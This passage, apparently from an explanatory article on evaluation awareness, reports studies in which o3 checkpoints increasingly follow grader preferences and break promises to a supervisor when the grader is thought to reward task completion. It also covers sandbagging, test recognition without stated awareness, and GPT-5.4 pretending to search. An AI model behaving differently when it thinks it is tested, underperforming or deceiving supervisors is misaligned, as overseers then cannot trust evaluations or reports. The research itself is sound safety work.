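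The researchers therefore taught models that the two disagree. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same tasks. In further pairs, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law took the place of users. The measure is

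Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

R₁ is how often a copy uses the style after learning that the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it uses the style after learning that the other party prefers it. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other party's.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the three other parties. Δ changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the trend was specific to graders.

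Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition:

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
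| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In each condition, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. So an honesty test of the late version could give almost any result, depending on what the model believed the test rewarded.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party, and Δ usually identified that party. However, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 results come from unfinished versions, not the released model, and the trend was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding evaluations.

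### What a system can do and how it tends to behave

Recognising a test doesn't make a model more skilled, unlike training that targets a benchmark. A high score on a capability test therefore remains good evidence of ability, unless the model used the recognition to look up the answers. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is the reassuring result.

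Measures of behaviour are much more vulnerable to test recognition. They estimate how often a model does something it could just as easily not do, such as lie, cheat or refuse a request. The model needs no new ability to change this behaviour, so d can cover most of the scale, as it did for the late version of o3.

The direction of the effect also depends on the kind of test the model infers. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when it treated a request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. A single rate of evaluation awareness would combine these two cases.

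### Does mentioning a test change anything?

Sceptics point out that a model may remark that it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. A correlation between such remarks and good behaviour doesn't show that one causes the other, since a blatant test of honesty could prompt both the remark and the honesty. A better experiment is to edit the remarks in the model's reasoning, but the results of doing so conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed such remarks in open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. In earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, the same kind of edit changed how often models acted covertly.

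But a model may still recognise a test after its remarks about being tested are removed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no stated awareness of being tested, and the correlation between the internal signal and stated awareness stayed below 0.19.

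Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models deliberately trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in use. When the researchers resampled the reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test, the gap between tests and use was still 7 points in one model and 65 in another. This shows that a model can behave differently in a test without mentioning it, but not how often this happens in models that weren't trained to do it.

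Other experiments alter a model's internal activity directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing activity linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Such changes may affect more than test recognition. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered three open-weight models in a similar way, the effect on compliance with harmful requests varied in size and direction.

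The sceptics are therefore right that a count of remarks is poor evidence that a score is distorted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges, about its own monitoring, that a count of zero is equally poor evidence that a score is sound. The value of d also changed greatly between the two Fable releases, so an estimate for an older model may not hold for its successor.

### Testing on real conversations

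Williams and colleagues try to estimate U directly. They take the start of real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in these simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

After each release, the researchers compared their estimates with the actual rates. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but individual estimates could be far off. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 estimates were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, although they were usually better where rates had changed by at least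 half.

Outsiders can do the same with public conversations. The typical error then rises from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Simulations are still unlikely to include rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. To study such failures, evaluators have to construct situations that provoke them, and those are the situations a model can most easily recognise as tests.
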